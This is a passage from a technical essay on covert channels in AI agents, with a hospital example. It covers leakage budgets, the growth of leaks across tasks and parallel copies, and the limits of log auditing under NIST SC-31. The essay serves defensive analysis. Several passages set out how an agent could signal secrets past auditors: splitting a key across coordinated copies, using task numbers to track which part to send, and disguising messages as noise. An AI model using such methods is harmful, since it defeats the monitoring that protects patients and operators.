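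Gligor treats channels that leak a fixed amount and then stop working as a real threat only if that amount is large. That makes sense for satellite images but not for diagnoses, which a small leak can reveal. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sufficiently fast, continuous leak would compromise. The hospital's agent belongs to the first group, so its limit should be set in bits per secret rather than bits per second.

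### A budget for one agent

Suppose another agent makes 200 calls per task, and an analyst has shown that each call can carry at most 0.05 bits. The limit per task is

$$200 \times 0.05 = 10 \text{ bits.}$$

The number of tasks needed to leak a secret depends on its size:

| Secret | Size | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 |
| One of four diagnoses | 2 bits | 1 |
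| A random four-digit PIN | 13.3 bits | 2 |
| A 64-bit key | 64 bits | 7 |
| A 256-bit key | 256 bits | 26 |
| One of Gligor's satellite images | 2.1 million bits | about 210,000 |

These numbers are for a sender who uses the channel as efficiently as possible. The budget protects the image very well and the 256-bit key somewhat, but it doesn't protect the diagnosis at all.

A reader can learn something about a yes-or-no answer in fewer than the 20 calls you get by dividing one bit by 0.05. Suppose each call transmits a yes or a no, and random noise sometimes reverses it. At a capacity of 0.05 bits per call, the reader gets the right answer from a single call 63% of the time, which already exceeds the hospital's 60% limit. If the agent repeats the answer and the reader goes by the majority, the reader is right about 88% of the time after 20 calls. After all 200, the reader is wrong about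 once in 12,000 tasks.

The 0.05 bits also have to cover everything the reader can see, including delays. Another 6.3 bits per call from timing would raise the limit to 1,270 bits per task, enough to leak the 256-bit key in a single task. An analyst who isn't sure the list of channels is complete should treat the budget as provisional.

The analyst can also derive the leakage limit from the secret being protected. If the operator replaces a 256-bit key after every ten tasks and wants no more than 50 bits of it to leak, each task may leak at most five bits. At 200 calls per task, this allows 0.025 bits per call, which is half the current limit.

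### When leaks add up

Let $S$ be a secret that the agent can read in each of $N$ tasks, $R_i$ the record of task $i$, and $b$ the limit per task. The records together can reveal at most

$$I(S;R_1,\dots,R_N) \le \min\big(H(S),\,Nb\big).$$

The leak therefore grows with every task until it reaches the size of the secret. Fletcher and colleagues point out the same problem with their processor. If one run can leak 32 bits, an operator who runs the customer's data ten times may get 320 bits.

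Leakage also adds up across parallel copies of an agent. If 26 copies have the same 256-bit key and each can send up to 10 bits, together they could leak the whole key at once. They would need some coordination to send different parts of the key, but an upper limit should allow for that.

Resetting an agent's memory between tasks stops it from carrying a secret from one task into the next. But if the operator's instructions contain the same key every time, the agent reads it again. It may not remember which part it has already sent, but it could use the date or task number to choose the next one. A reader who keeps the old logs can still put the parts together.

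To stop the leak from growing, the operator has to change what each task can read:

| Arrangement | Most that 26 tasks can leak |
|---|---|
| Same 256-bit key in every task | The whole key |
| Same key, with the agent's memory reset each time | The whole key |
| A new, unrelated key for each task | 10 bits of each key |
| Separate software uses the key, and the agent can't read it | Nothing |

The third arrangement works only if old keys don't reappear in saved notes, tool results or other shared files. The fourth is best for passwords and keys, since an agent rarely needs to read a key to use a service. Fletcher and colleagues protect their encryption key this way and apply the leakage limit only to the customer's data. The fourth arrangement doesn't work for a diagnosis that the agent needs for its job. Handling one patient per task keeps the agent from leaking one patient's diagnosis during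 another's task, but 10 bits are still more than enough to leak a diagnosis during that patient's own task.

Separation can also fail when a session is repeated. Fletcher and colleagues considered fixing the program, data and starting state so that every repeat would have the same timing and reveal nothing new. They rejected this because other activity on the shared memory changes how long each access takes, so the processor may select different rates and leak more. Instead, their processor deletes the session's key afterwards, so nobody can run the encrypted data again. An operator who reruns an agent with the same seed faces a similar risk, because differences in batch size can change the rounding and eventually the agent's choices.

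### What auditing can catch

If some leakage has to remain, an operator can audit the logs for evidence of signalling. Gligor regards auditing mainly as a deterrent, because anyone can still use the channel but risks being discovered. The 1985 criteria required systems to be able to audit their channels but did not require anyone to do the auditing, which weakens the deterrent.

An audit needs a record of who changed the channel's variable and who read it. Ordinary logs of the time recorded the operation and whether it succeeded, but often not the variable. Similarly, if an agent's log records that the agent used the third search tool but not which tools were available, an auditor can't tell whether the agent had a choice. The hospital could record the available tools in its own log, which it should keep from the contractor because the extra detail might also leak information.

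Even with a complete log, an auditor usually can't recover what leaked or distinguish a message from meaningless variation, because a sender can encrypt the message to look like random noise. According to Gligor, the only patterns auditors can safely dismiss as noise are constant runs of zeros or ones. But a sender who combines several channels can sometimes make a real message look like a constant run.

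Innocent behaviour can also look like signalling. An agent may choose an unusual tool to send a message, but it may also do so because its usual tool is down or the request was worded differently. The earlier rule for 20-call logs wrongly flagged an ordinary agent about once in 2,400 logs, so a hospital with 24,000 such logs a month would get about ten false alarms. If the rule also flagged one log that really contained a message, an investigator would have about 11 flagged logs to check.

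Audits work best when a leak takes a long time. An auditor who reviews logs once a day has a fair chance of noticing an hour-long leak of image data, but finds a leaked key only hours after it got out. A one-bit message may take only one call. Auditing therefore can't make up for a leakage budget that lets short secrets through. Once an auditor confirms that someone used a channel, though, an estimate of how much leaked can help the operator decide which keys to replace.

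Noise may make auditing harder. Gligor suggests that a sender might prefer a noisy channel to a clean one because auditors are less likely to correctly recognise its use. An operator who adds noise to an agent's choices should therefore keep a private record of the original choices.

### What to write down

Control SC-31 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, is a current model for documenting such an analysis. Under SC-31, an organisation identifies possible covert channels and estimates the maximum rate of each. It can also test which channels are exploitable, reduce their rates to chosen values, and measure the rates in the system's operating environment. NIST leaves each organisation to choose the values, much as Gligor recommended in 1993.

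According to CSF Tools' reference page *SC-31*, NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems do not include SC-31, the control for covert-channel analysis. NIST did not change those sets in its August 2025 update. A hospital that adopted even the strictest set would therefore still have to choose to do a covert-channel analysis. NIST has also proposed adapting its controls to AI, with separate cases for single agents and groups of agents.

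SC-31 doesn't ask for a list of assumptions or say when to repeat the analysis. Both matter for an agent, whose model and tools change often. Gligor's guide asks developers to describe the conditions of each measurement and how sensitive the result is to changes in them. It also asks them to identify any storage channels that nobody can audit. Combining these requirements, the hospital's record might look like this:

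| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | The contractor may not learn anything about a patient's health |
| Channels found | Every field in the real log, with reasons for any that the analyst excluded |
| Upper limits | Tool choice and order: 7.9 bits per turn before the fixed rules, 1 bit after |
| Assumptions | The five search tools are equivalent, and no call needs another's result |
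| Tests after the changes | Decoder accuracy on planted diagnoses, with the number of logs and the methods tried |
| Remaining leakage | 1 bit per turn from the drug database call, with timing and errors listed separately |
| Auditing | Which channels the logs can expose, and which they can't |
| Decision | Who accepted the remaining leakage, for which readers and until when |
| Reasons to repeat | A new model, tool, prompt, log field or reader |

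The test should use the system as it runs after the changes. For example, a rule that sorts the calls has no effect if a later update bypasses the code that applies it.

NIST notes that developers are in the best position to find possible channels, and Gligor leaves the acceptable limits to the people who approve a system for a particular use. The agent's supplier should therefore document the channels and their limits, and the hospital should decide what to accept.

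The remaining bit from the drug database shows how such a decision might go. At one turn a minute, the channel carries at most 0.017 bits per second, far below the 1985 threshold for auditing, but the call can still reveal a pregnancy. The hospital should not accept this leak, because it can leave those calls out of the contractor's log without affecting the agent's work. The company that runs the database would still see the calls, so the hospital has to decide separately what that company may learn.

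Some changes that should trigger a new analysis happen without notice, like the model update that Blankenstein and colleagues ran into. The hospital should therefore repeat the test with planted diagnoses on a schedule as well as after known changes. In its rules for buying systems, NIST suggests requiring a similar plan from developers, covering what they will check, how often, and what they will do if a safeguard stops working. For this agent, the hospital could stop sending logs to the contractor until somebody finds the cause.
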